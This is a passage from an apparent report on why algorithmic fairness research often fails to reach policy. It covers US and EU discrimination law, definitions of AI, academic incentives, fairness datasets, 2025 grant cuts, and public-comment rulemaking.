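Alice Xiang and Inioluwa Deborah Raji trace part of this mismatch to vocabulary in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (summarised by Xiang in Partnership on AI's *To Prevent Algorithmic Bias, Legal and Technical Definitions around Algorithmic Fairness*). When computer scientists write about a protected class, they often mean women or a minority. US law also protects men and white people, and many landmark cases had white male plaintiffs. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), for example, the city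 of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had outscored minority candidates, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination. Xiang and Raji warn that courts could find a biased algorithm lawful and the attempt to correct it unlawful.

In a later law review article, Xiang (2021) proposed a solution based on causal inference, a set of statistical methods for separating causes from correlations. The Supreme Court has required a causal connection between a decision process and the unequal outcome. A developer could therefore use data on race specifically to remove race's causal influence on the decisions. But it is difficult to prove what that influence is. Chien and colleagues found that the field still lacks validated causal methods and worked examples that would stand up in court.

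Another option is to use data on sex only to compare models, and then apply one model with one cut-off to everybody. The company could have found the second model in the hiring example this way. This approach fits well with the statute's provision on alternative practices, but the company would still be choosing a model partly for its effect on women. The current administration is suspicious of that kind of motive. When the Justice Department announced the June 2026 opinion, it said that the EEOC's guidelines "pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination". Later that month the EEOC voted to withdraw its guidance on voluntary affirmative action, although the main Supreme Court decisions on the subject still stand (J. J. Keller, *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans*, 2026). Employers risk private lawsuits if they leave a disparity alone, but correcting it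 too directly risks a claim of intentional discrimination.

### European equality law

EU law has a similar idea, called indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. But EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell reviewed decisions of the EU's Court of Justice and found no consistent threshold for how large a disadvantage must be, or even a settled way to measure it. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare and what evidence is enough, so the decisions don't give developers a number to program into a hiring tool.

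The same three researchers raised a deeper objection in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2020). They called a fairness metric bias-preserving if a system that reproduced its training labels perfectly would always satisfy it. Equal opportunity is one such metric. A perfect version of the company's software would select all 160 qualified men and all 60 qualified women, scoring 100% for both groups. But it would still select 40% of men and 30% of women, a ratio of 0.75. Its selections would reflect whatever had made women less likely to be qualified or led supervisors to rate them lower.

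Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims to reduce existing inequalities, so anyone who uses a bias-preserving metric should have to justify it. They favour a statistic that compares the groups' outcomes among applicants who share a relevant characteristic, such as a degree, and they would let the judge decide whether the remaining gap is acceptable. Their argument rests on the law's purposes, and an employer with a well-tested job requirement could still justify a large gap. But the argument does show that a company could meet the field's best-known metric and still have to defend its software before a European judge.

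### Which software counts as AI

Title VII applies to any selection practice, including a paper test, so the EEOC never has to decide whether a screening tool is artificial intelligence. Laws written specifically for AI need a definition, and researchers and policy writers sometimes define it differently. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) compared the two groups' definitions. Of 18 AI researchers who wrote a definition, 72% described systems that reason correctly or accomplish specified goals. Among the definitions in 40 policy documents, 57% compared AI to human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

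Eighteen people is a small group, but a second survey of 86 researchers had a similar result: 65% chose a definition of the goal-directed kind. The evidence on the policy side is weaker because the documents came from companies and campaign groups as well as governments. They are better evidence of how people wrote about AI policy in the late 2010s than of what legislators thought.

Krafft and colleagues worried that definitions based on human likeness would draw attention to future machines and away from ordinary software already in use. Earlier research in Seattle gave them some reason to worry. City employees there did not regard automated licence-plate readers as AI, whereas 80% of the researchers in the first survey did. A hiring tool that ranks applicants with a simple formula could similarly fall outside a law on AI. They recommended the definition of the Organisation for Economic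 Co-operation and Development, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The EU's AI Act has since adopted something close to it, which has narrowed this mismatch.

### The algorithm and the institution around it

Some critics think researchers would still be studying the wrong thing even with better metrics and clearer definitions. Green calls the field's usual method "formal algorithmic fairness" because it examines a single decision point in isolation. In the hiring example, a researcher could spend years on the choice between the 22% and the 65% without asking why fewer of the women were qualified or what happens to the people the software rejects. Green wants research to start with those two questions, and reformers to reduce both the inequalities that influence decisions and the harm that unfavorable decisions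 cause. Reducing those inequalities would also loosen the mathematical constraint, because the metrics would no longer have to conflict if equal shares of men and women were qualified.

Narayanan also argues that computer scientists took to fairness because it let them set the organisation aside and work on a clean technical problem, while legal scholars took to it because it supplied new puzzles under established law. This approach misses some harms. Employers use automated personality tests and one-way video interviews mostly for low-paid jobs, such as retail and call-centre work, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. A metric applied to one system at a time cannot detect that disparity, nor can a metric show that people have no way to appeal. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, often on flawed data and with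 no chance to contest it, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Narayanan's criticism applies to the law as well as to the metrics. He suspects that some hiring tools are little more than elaborate random number generators. A tool that chose at random would select men and women at about the same rate, so it would pass the four-fifths rule and meet the equal opportunity metric. A disparate-impact claim would then fail at the first stage. The employer would never have to show that the tool had anything to do with the job, because courts consider Burrows's question about what the job requires only after someone has proved a disparity.

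The best reply to both critics is that enforcers could use a narrow measurement. Narayanan accepts part of this. He agrees that bias is easier to quantify in a centralised automated system than in scattered human decisions, and he counts Facebook's changes to its advertising system among the field's few successes.

Kim and Eisler go much further, although they don't address Green or Narayanan. They argue that disparate-impact law suits algorithmic decisions better than human ones. An investigator can run the company's software again on the same 600 applicants, or change one detail in each application and compare the results, which nobody can do with a manager's judgment. The investigator can show that the results are unequal without understanding how the model works. And an employer who can't explain the model will struggle to prove that it is job-related.

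If Kim and Eisler are right, there should by now be many successful cases, and there aren't. They blame a lack of information: applicants often don't know that software screened them, and they see only their own result. Kim and Eisler would let testers submit fictitious applications, make companies report outcomes by group, and give regulators the right to audit. Their explanation is plausible but hard to check, because a case that nobody files leaves no record. They also assume the software is the whole hiring practice being challenged. If each employer sets its own cut-off, or recruiters overrule the scores, rerunning the model won't reproduce the decisions people are complaining about.

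How far researchers should follow Green and Narayanan depends partly on whom the research is for. The Supreme Court requires proof of causation in disparate-impact cases so that defendants aren't held liable for disparities they did not create. A judge would therefore treat many of the causes Green wants to study, such as unequal schooling, as outside the case. But a legislator deciding whether employers should use such tools at all, or whether to pay for training, needs research on those causes.

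## Access, timetables and career incentives

Researchers and legislators have different timetables and incentives. A researcher studying a hiring tool needs publications that a promotion committee will value, and can spend years on them, while a legislator deciding whether to allow the tool needs something usable before the session ends.

### What computing departments reward

Most academic fields publish their best work in journals, but computer scientists mostly prefer conferences. In *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) describe conference papers as "on par with or preferred to journals" and say that competitive conferences may accept fewer than 20% of submissions. They wrote this advice for the Computing Research Association, which represents nearly 300 North American departments, laboratories and companies. They also mention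 law briefs as another way to share research, so a department that follows the advice could give researchers some credit for writing one.

Longer guidance from the same group, *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), defines research achievement mainly by how much someone's ideas affect the field. It lists advising government and working on technical standards under service, alongside reviewing papers and organising conferences. The group wants departments to recognise service, but research universities usually give it much less weight than research. If a professor writes a four-page memo on how a state agency should treat an employer with only forty applicants, it will probably count as service even if the agency takes the advice, while a new fairness metric counts as research even if no agency uses it.

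Universities elsewhere have similar priorities. According to Times Higher Education's *Global South professorial promotions ‘rely too much on metrics’*, a 2025 study of promotion rules in 121 countries found that 97% of institutions mentioned research outputs, 93% teaching and 79% success in winning funding. These percentages don't measure how heavily committees weigh each item.

Reviewers also want novelty, which counts against the papers that officials could use most. Officials rarely need a single new result. A review of many studies would help them more, as would a repeat of an old study to check its result. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, writes that AI researchers give surveys and meta-analyses less prestige than new findings, and that the call for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, does not mention either.

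Researchers also get little credit for replications. *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research* (2026) surveyed people in that field about repeating studies, and more than half of the written responses discussed bias towards novelty. People who answer a survey about replication probably care about it more than most. But Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a similar complaint about machine learning, whose main conferences have no official place for refutations. They describe a researcher who discovered that a claimed improvement relied on a badly tuned comparison. The researcher thought the field would not value a paper about the error and documented it only on Twitter. An official who found the claim in the literature would not find the correction there.

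Work with organisations outside the university is also slow. Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, interviewed 26 researchers, mostly academics, who develop AI with partners such as charities, hospitals and government agencies. One said that a doctoral student on such a project might do months of engineering with no clear route to a paper, while other students published three a year. Another used to "smuggle" field work into conference papers by presenting it as an application of a new method, and put a lot of effort into unnecessary improvements to the method. One of the study's own authors had added trivial theorems to satisfy reviewers. These projects aimed to deploy software rather than change rules, but a professor who works for a year helping an agency draft guidance has the same problem.

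Policy work doesn't always hurt a career. According to *Do Researchers Benefit Career-wise from Involvement in International Policy Guideline Development?* (2025), researchers who helped write international guidelines later gained academic and policy citations. But organisations may invite people whose careers are already going well, so the guideline work may not have caused the increase. Junior researchers, whose careers would suffer most from a year without papers, probably get fewer of these invitations.

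### The same few datasets

Researchers can rarely examine the systems that people complain about. A retailer has little reason to give its applicants' records to a professor, and its software vendor may treat the model as a trade secret. Many fairness researchers therefore test their methods on the same public datasets, especially Adult (US census records, for predicting income), German Credit and the COMPAS data that ProPublica published.

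In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined how fairness researchers use data, coding 280 experiments from 142 papers on 36 datasets. None of the datasets recorded religion, although every anti-discrimination law and human-rights text they checked protects it. Only three recorded disability or health conditions, and no experiment used that information, so an investigator handling a deaf applicant's complaint about an automated video interview would find no experiments on disability in this sample.

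Researchers also drop racial minorities from the data or merge them with other groups. The COMPAS data has six racial categories, but of the 59 papers that explained how they handled race, only one kept all six. Of the rest, 38 discarded people from some groups and 20 merged groups, and 53 of the 59 compared only two groups. This is convenient because many methods are simpler with two groups and results for small groups are unstable. As a result, almost none of these papers had results for Native American defendants.

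Choices about preparing data can even reverse a conclusion. Nine of the papers used records of a Portuguese bank's telemarketing calls and prepared the data in seven different ways. The versions differed, for example, in whether customers were compared by age, job or marital status, and in where the ages were divided. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each version and ranked them by predictive performance and by fairness, measured as the gap in error rates between groups. The correlation between rankings from different versions, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.75 for performance but only 0.04 for fairness. In one comparison, the second-fairest model on one version was the second-least fair on another.

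A regulator who wanted to recommend the fairest method would need to know exactly how researchers had prepared the data. In half of the experiments, readers could not tell for certain which variables the model used. The papers reporting these experiments date from 2021 or earlier, but Simson and colleagues found largely the same practices in a set of papers from 2023, apart from the rapid adoption of the newer Folktables datasets.

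A company can offer researchers better data, but it sets the conditions. *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Fahimi, Russo and colleagues, 2024) draws on 2022 interviews with ten senior computer scientists in Europe, most of them collaborators on one EU-funded project about fair AI. The private partners they mentioned most often were banks, insurers and credit agencies. One researcher had considered building several credit models with a bank, each predicting default over a different period, but the bank's budget would not cover them. Project funding usually lasted three to five years, and researchers often dropped or cut short studies with real users. One professor sent doctoral students to partner organisations to do "short ethnographic studies", which lasted a few days and involved no formal training.

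The researchers also encountered regulation mainly through these partners. One said that a company's interest in fairness techniques came from the law, and that companies had likewise ignored privacy until it was regulated. Another was working with an insurer that did not necessarily consider its models unfair but wanted to prepare for possible legislation and even "steer the discussion" about it. Researchers in this position learn what a company needs to comply but not what an enforcer needs to prove a violation. Ten interviews can't show how common this is, and contact with officials may have grown since the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024.

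### Industry money and the 2025 grant cuts

Companies also pay researchers directly. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites an earlier study in which a large majority of computer science faculty had taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. This does not show that anyone changed a result. The money is more likely to influence which questions researchers ask, since a company has more reason to fund a tool for reducing bias in its models than a study of whether a regulator should ban those models.

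Public grants are the main alternative, and in the United States they became much less dependable in 2025. In April the National Science Foundation (NSF) began to terminate grants, targeting work on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. Miller and Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, lost a grant for research on AI literacy without official explanation. Fiesler had thought this one was "totally safe". *Federal science cuts roil university labs*, in the Indianapolis Business Journal, reported that the first 380 or so projects terminated also included a computer scientist's work on how AI tools could mitigate bias in medical information.

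By late May 2025, the NSF had reported terminating more than 1,700 grants (AERA, *NSF Continues Grant Terminations*, 2025). Over the whole year, the NSF and the National Institutes of Health terminated or froze more than 3,800 grants with about $3 billion in remaining funds, according to Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*.

Most of these grants were unrelated to algorithms. *NSF's grant cuts fall heaviest on scientists from underrepresented groups* reported that more than half of the first 1,500 NSF terminations were for projects to bring under-represented groups into science. Grant Witness' undated *NSF Summary* lists 1,043 terminated grants across the agency, including 85 in the computing directorate worth $44.6 million. None of these counts separates out algorithmic fairness research, so the direct loss to the field is unknown.

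The cuts may also have discouraged researchers from applying, because nobody could tell which topics were safe. The Hechinger Report noted that only 40% of the grants terminated by early May were on a list of 3,400 that Senator Ted Cruz had compiled and criticised, and that it was unclear how the NSF was choosing which grants to end. A researcher who studies racial bias in lending software could reasonably decide to change topics or seek funding from a bank.

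### Britain's reward for impact

Britain has tried to change the incentives. Its Research Excellence Framework, a periodic national assessment, helps determine how much research funding each university gets. Departments must submit case studies of their research's effects outside academia, including on public policy. These counted for 20% of the score in 2014 and 25% in 2021. A professor whose work on hiring software changed official guidance could therefore bring the university money, a much stronger reward than credit for "service".

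The UK's Research Excellence Framework rewards impact outside academia, but this reward reaches only some researchers. In 2021, a department with 30 research staff needed only three impact case studies, so most of its members did not have to produce one. Szomszor and Adie found that few publicly funded UK projects report any influence on policy.

Critics of this "impact agenda" object that policy influence is hard to define and even harder to attribute to one piece of research. Universities choose their own success stories, and few people have checked the claimed effects with sound social-science methods. Rewarding researchers who already have good contacts can also reinforce inequalities by race, gender, seniority and type of university.

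Case studies also suit fairness research poorly, because its main success has been conceptual use. A case study needs evidence of a specific effect, such as a letter from an official or a reference in a guideline. It is much easier to document that one agency adopted a metric than that a hundred officials came to see software as a possible source of discrimination. Assessors consider the quality of the underlying research, but a researcher could still earn credit for persuading an agency to adopt a metric that later proves useless.

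### Policymakers' deadlines and risks

Policymakers have less time than researchers. Colorado limits its regular legislative session to 120 days a year, and Texas limits its to 140 days every two years. Many state legislators have other jobs and share a small professional staff, whose members may handle AI along with several other subjects. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and federal agencies have recently lost technical staff. An aide who has to amend a bill within days can't wait three years for a research project to finish, or ten years for officials to cite a paper. Researchers may also start late. Critics cited in *Regulating AI* (2026) say that specialists in human-computer interaction have often engaged with policy only once a harm was evident.

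Agencies can take longer over a rule, but they have to defend it in court. US judges can strike down a rule if the agency hasn't given adequate reasons for it, and in 2024 they stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. If an agency ordered employers to use whichever model had the smallest gap in error rates, an employer's lawyer could cite Simson and colleagues and ask which version of the data the agency meant. A crude threshold like the four-fifths rule is easier to state and to apply consistently, which probably helps explain why it has lasted since 1978 despite the criticism.

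An inconclusive finding also causes more trouble for an official than for a researcher. In the smaller version of the hiring example, with 300 applicants, the impact ratio was 0.73 but the gap was not statistically significant. A researcher could publish that result and ask for more data. An official who had commissioned the study would have to decide whether to act on it. Employers would say, correctly, that the study had failed to show discrimination, and the rejected applicants would say, also correctly, that the ratio was well below 0.80. The official might reasonably conclude that it would have been safer not to commission the study.

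### What AI summaries can fix

People who want more research in policy often complain about paywalls, jargon and length. These are barriers of access, which keep officials from obtaining or understanding a useful finding. There are also barriers of relevance, where officials can easily read a paper but it doesn't answer their question.

Most of the research that UK officials cite is free to read. Stephan (2022), in *Does Open Access Result In More Policy Citations?*, reported an analysis of Overton's data in which 70% of the articles cited by the UK government between 2017 and 2022 were free to read, as were 80% of those cited in research briefings for Parliament. The analysis can't show whether officials chose these papers because they were free. The high shares may also reflect British funders' rules, which require open access for much of the research they pay for. Paywalls should be even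 less of a problem in algorithmic fairness, where researchers post much of their work online as preprints.

Language models now make jargon and length much less of a problem. A legislative aide can give a model a 25-page conference paper, ask for a one-page summary in plain English, and then ask what an unfamiliar term means. Bommasani thinks the lay summaries some conferences now ask for will add little for policymakers, because a model can produce similar ones on demand. But the model may misstate a result, and an aide who could not follow the original would have trouble noticing.

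But a model cannot summarise a comparison that researchers have not made. Bommasani also says that generic summaries cannot replace policy briefs that apply the evidence to a particular policy context. A model could draft such a brief if the aide supplied the bill and the local facts, but the brief would rely on the same literature, which covers only two racial groups and has no data on religion.

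Even people with good access to research don't necessarily keep up with it. Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab (2026), in *From Awareness to Action*, surveyed 73 people working on machine learning and public health in the Netherlands, mostly at universities, hospitals and government bodies. They found that 37% did not keep up with work on algorithmic fairness, and about 70% had received little or no training in it. The sample was not random, so the percentages describe only the respondents. Lack of time may explain the result just as well as lack of relevance does, but paywalls probably explain little of it.

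Researchers often don't say what a policymaker should do with their results. Tran, Liu and Nguyen (2026), in *The Policy Deficit in AI x Social-Emotional Learning Research*, reviewed 65 papers on AI and the teaching of social and emotional skills, and found that 47 stated no policy implications. Their review covers education, but the problem is recognisable in fairness research too. If an official asked a language model for the policy recommendations in those 47 papers, any it gave would be made up.

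### Acting before the evidence is in

Policymakers must also decide how much evidence to demand before they act. Casper and colleagues argue that demanding too much is self-defeating. Companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems and have little reason to publish anything embarrassing. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, such as openly hostile output from a language model, and may neglect subtler biases. A government that waits for companies and researchers to produce proof will overlook harms that nobody was able to study and do nothing to make better evidence available.

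Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it, for example by making them keep records and report problems. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but say it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registers of models, independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

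Most of the list is for developers of the most advanced AI models, not sellers of hiring software. But the mandatory mortgage reports that the Navy Federal plaintiffs relied on are already a working example for fairness enforcement. People who suspect that a hiring tool is unfair usually have no such data to start from.

Some people in politics, business and universities favour waiting for stronger evidence before regulating AI. In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. The reasoning is that a law is difficult to undo, and a mistaken one can burden useful systems while missing harmful ones. The investor Martin Casado wants to establish first what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. California's governor, Gavin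 Newsom, also called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024.

Much of that debate was about catastrophes that nobody has observed, whereas courts and agencies have already dealt with complaints of algorithmic discrimination. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, still argued that there "really hasn't been massive evidence" of it. The 15 US actions that Chien and colleagues found are not massive evidence, but few people will file a case over discrimination they cannot see. Waiting longer won't reveal how common such discrimination is unless somebody has to report the outcomes.

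Casper and colleagues are suspicious of some calls for more evidence, because tobacco and fossil-fuel interests used similar arguments to delay regulation. They also point out that five of the seventeen authors had commercial affiliations that the article did not list, though it later added a general note about unlisted affiliations. Those affiliations are a good reason to read the article's argument carefully, but they do not refute it. The two sides are closer than they seem, since the seventeen authors also called for a registry and incident reporting, although they didn't specify what regulators should do about either.

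The harder objections concern cost and what happens to the information. Casper and colleagues reply that documentation costs far less than a substantive restriction, and that the leading AI developers have already committed to some of the most demanding items. They say that if reports later lead to stricter rules, it will be because the evidence persuaded people.

These replies are less convincing for hiring, where a reporting duty could fall on thousands of ordinary employers. A firm with forty applicants would pay for a report based on too few people to support any conclusion. The duty would probably be better placed on vendors, who could combine results from many employers using the same tool into samples large enough to test.

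## Public comments and calls for evidence

Before a US federal agency could require vendors of hiring software to report their results by group, it would normally have to publish a draft rule and let anyone comment on it, a procedure called notice-and-comment rulemaking. A fairness researcher can comment without an invitation or contacts, and the agency has to consider the comment.

### From a draft rule to a court

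Some agencies begin with a request for information, which asks open questions before any draft exists. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency then publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites written comments. If the draft made vendors report an impact ratio for every employer that uses their software, a statistician might comment that the ratio means little for an employer with forty applicants and suggest pooling small employers. Officials decide what to change, then publish the final rule with an explanation. The explanation must respond to significant comments (roughly, those that would change the rule if they were right). People harmed by the rule can then ask a court to strike it down.

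An agency's duty to respond to comments applies to proposed rules. If it has only requested information, it can read the answers and do nothing. Some of the largest calls for public comment on AI have been requests for information. NITRD, a federal programme for computing research, lists 10,068 responses to the 2025 request for ideas for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

Agencies can skip notice and comment in some cases, such as when they issue guidance on how they read a statute or have "good cause" to act quickly. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) cites an analysis of final rules issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025, in which about 31% had not gone through notice and comment.

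### Who supplies the research

For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran and colleagues collected 40 dockets (the files for individual proposed rules or requests) from 10 agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. The dockets had drawn 13,698 comments, but 10,452 of these were under two pages, and most of those came from individuals. After removing the short comments, duplicates, and files without usable text, the researchers had 2,664 substantive comments. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against about 100 comments that people had marked up by hand.

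University comments contained 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. For research articles alone, the ratio was about eight (the paper gives both 8.16 and 7.84). Businesses mostly cited websites. Civil society groups cited every kind of source at least twice as often as businesses did. Preprints made up 41.9% of research citations overall, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter.

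Many commenters cited work by their own organisation, but 38 of them (13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations) made 55% of these citations. Universities cited their own research most, which accounted for 462 of the 1,146 research works they cited, compared with 117 of 748 for businesses. Excluding these, universities cited 684 research works and businesses 631, so the two groups brought in similar amounts of outside research. This comparison is a little unfair to universities, because a law professor who cites a computer scientist at the same university counts as citing her own organisation.

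Tran and colleagues report that 709 comments came from businesses, the largest group, but give no figure for universities. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) counted respondents to three government consultations on AI. In the United States, 25 of 326 responses to a request about openly released AI models came from universities, think tanks and other research bodies. In Australia the figure was 66 of 447. In Colombia, 42 of 73 respondents came from academia.

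Part of that difference probably comes from the forms. Colombia asked people which sector they worked in, so a professor writing in her own name counted as academia, whereas in the other two countries she would probably have counted as an individual. Even so, research bodies, including think tanks, sent only about 8% of the American responses. None of these consultations was specifically about fairness, so the number of fairness researchers who comment is unknown.

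### Whether comments change rules

Tran and colleagues could not test whether this evidence changed any rules, partly because many of the dockets they studied haven't produced a rule. They summarise a broader study, Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), which covers 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Love found that in about two-thirds of the cases where agencies cited comments, they did not change the binding text.

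Other counts are similar. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) assembled 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies over ten years and used language models to match them to agencies' responses. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they responded to and partly agreed with another 11%. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of economically important rules, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised, and did so more often when commenters only wanted clearer wording. These studies count different things (citations, comments and issues), so the similarity may be partly coincidence.

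The first two figures also leave out comments that agencies never answered. Spangher and colleagues could link only about 18% of all comments to a response, although many of the others were near-copies from organised campaigns. One 2017 proceeding on internet regulation drew about 25 million comments, many from such campaigns.

A rule may also change after a comment for reasons other than the comment. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) divided proposed rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) into 12,243 separate obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties. They matched comments to only 684 of these, yet the agency revised more than half of the total, sometimes only in wording. At least 89% of the revised obligations therefore had no matched comment. Fan and Yao suggest that White House review, litigation and officials changing their own minds may explain many of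 these revisions.

Obligations that drew five or more commenters were revised 69.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the rest. But within the same rulemaking, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The study's main weakness is its limited coverage of attachments. More than half of the comments in the full EPA collection consisted only of an attached file, and Fan and Yao recovered text from 1,634 of these. Universities and companies often comment by attaching a PDF, so the study probably missed many of the most technical comments.

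In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that only business comments influenced the content of final rules. Some earlier studies had found little sign that businesses had such an advantage. If the 2006 result holds for AI, the most influential commenters are businesses, which cite less research than any other group except individuals.

A survey of 115 former EPA regulators by Rachel Topazian and colleagues (2024) offers a possible explanation. The regulators valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, and companies often have data that nobody else does. A vendor can tell an agency what it costs to audit its software, or how many of its clients have fewer than forty applicants, which a professor can't find in the literature. The survey records what former officials said they valued, so it can't show which comments changed their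 minds, but it suggests that a specific change to the draft, supported by evidence, is worth more than a long reference list.

Some evidence from actual decisions suggests that the quality of a comment matters. Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, studied comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission responded more to higher-quality comments, but no more to committee chairs and members of the majority party than to others. Researchers may also have more influence if they comment jointly with other groups. The Niskanen Center describes research in which agencies were especially likely to change rules after comments from coalitions of different kinds of organisations.

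### Industry capture through information

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described in 2010 how companies might gain control of a rule by submitting so much technical material that only other well-funded groups could keep up. Wagner called this "information capture". Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone have this effect in AI policy, because businesses cited less evidence than most other commenters.

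But their main comparison holds comment length constant, and much of Wagner's concern was about volume. They also excluded supplementary attachments. A company could submit 200 pages of cost estimates with hardly any citations, and a small civil rights group would still struggle to check them. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses and government sources at more than twice the rate. Companies may leave the citing of sources to their trade associations.

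Spangher and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. In their data, 63% of industry's claims were mainly about costs and 67% of law firms' claims were about legal authority, both of which agencies are obliged to address. Individuals' claims were spread across many more kinds of concern. Spangher and colleagues say this confirms Wagner's theory at scale. The pattern fits the theory, but companies would also write mostly about costs if they cared only about costs, and the comparison doesn't show that agencies gave companies what they wanted.

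The stronger reason for concern is that many rulemakings receive no comments from individual citizens or from groups representing consumers, workers or the environment, according to Rossi and Stack (2023). If only vendors comment on a rule about hiring software, their evidence will be unopposed, however few papers they cite.

### How a rejected comment can matter in court

Love argues that agencies cite comments they reject in order to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping the policy they wanted. A well-cited comment can also be useful in court, because courts generally judge a rule on the evidence the agency had when it made the decision. A study that nobody submitted will usually come too late.

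If the agency keeps its impact ratio for every employer and never mentions the statistician's objection, a vendor that sues can cite the comment and its studies to argue that the agency ignored a significant problem. For decades, courts treated a missing response as one sign that a rule was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual legal standard for an unreasonable decision. Levin (2025) explains that the Supreme Court recast responding to comments as a separate procedural duty in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). Citations help because an agency can dismiss an unsupported claim in a sentence, but has to respond to published evidence that contradicts its reasoning.

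*Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which well-resourced groups submitted huge comments that appeared to be aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. Agencies also seem to respond with lawsuits in mind. In *When Will They Listen?*, agencies gave much more detailed answers to comments on a rule's legal basis than to other comments, but rarely changed the policy as a result.

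Researchers can't control who uses their comments. A statistician may want a better reporting rule, but a vendor could use the same comment to try to get rid of the rule.

Winning in court may not settle the policy either. *Salt and Eat It or No Salt and Trash It?* describes a 2018 rule that relaxed nutrition standards for US school meals. After an advocacy group sued, a court threw out the rule because of a procedural error. The Department of Agriculture then proposed another relaxation, and the version that took effect in 2022 was stricter than the 2018 rule on whole grains but weaker than the original standards. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program points out that an unlawful change can also have practical effects before a court rules, for example by giving companies longer to comply.

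### Calls for evidence in Britain and the EU

The United States is unusual in asking the whole public to comment on complete drafts of regulations. Many other developed countries mainly consult particular groups, according to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 151*. Britain and the EU also have open calls. British departments run public consultations, parliamentary committees issue calls for evidence, and departments publish lists of questions they want researchers to answer. The European Commission issues calls for evidence before it drafts a law and takes feedback on the proposal afterwards.

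An early call gives researchers a chance to influence what a law is about before officials have committed to a draft. But the legal duty to respond is weaker than in the United States. British courts can overturn a department's decision if it did not conscientiously consider the replies to its consultation, but they can't strike down an Act of Parliament on that ground. EU law gives people who answer the Commission's calls no general right to a reasoned reply. A well-cited submission that officials ignore is therefore less likely to be useful later in court than it would be under US law.

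Researchers also have to hear about a call in time to respond. Wincott, Jaso Tamame and colleagues (2026), in *Overton Engage*, describe British openings as scattered across many websites and unevenly advertised. They cite earlier research that found informal networks and existing relationships influenced who took part. They built a free database of openings, including consultations, fellowships and research questions, and compared 5,059 British ones with papers from 161 UK institutions. They found at least one closely matching paper for 97.3% of the openings.

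University College London had the widest coverage, with close matches for about 75% of the openings. Some specialised institutions did as well or better in their own fields. King's College London matched about 70% of the defence openings, compared with about 50% each for University College London, Oxford and Cambridge. A department that consults only the best-known universities could therefore miss relevant expertise.

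The 97.3% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the software compared each opening with hundreds of thousands of abstracts and was likely to find something on a similar topic. When a language model graded a sample of the close matches, only 44% got top marks for relevance, expertise and scope. A consultation on hiring software could match a paper on fairness metrics that doesn't cover employers with forty applicants. Overton also sells access to the matching tool, so it has an interest in showing that relevant research can be found.

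Wincott and colleagues did not track who saw the openings or who responded, so they can't show how many more researchers would take part if they knew about these opportunities. They also cover places outside Britain in much less detail. The European Commission lists its calls on a single website, which should make them easier to find, but the study doesn't examine whether a wider range of researchers responds to them.

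## Advisory commissions and task forces

Governments appoint some researchers to advisory commissions, sometimes called task forces, committees or expert groups. Members meet officials repeatedly, question them and help write a report, whereas a researcher who answers a consultation may never find out who read the response. Members can also ask how a particular agency uses a particular system, a kind of detail that most fairness papers lack.

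### From mandate to report

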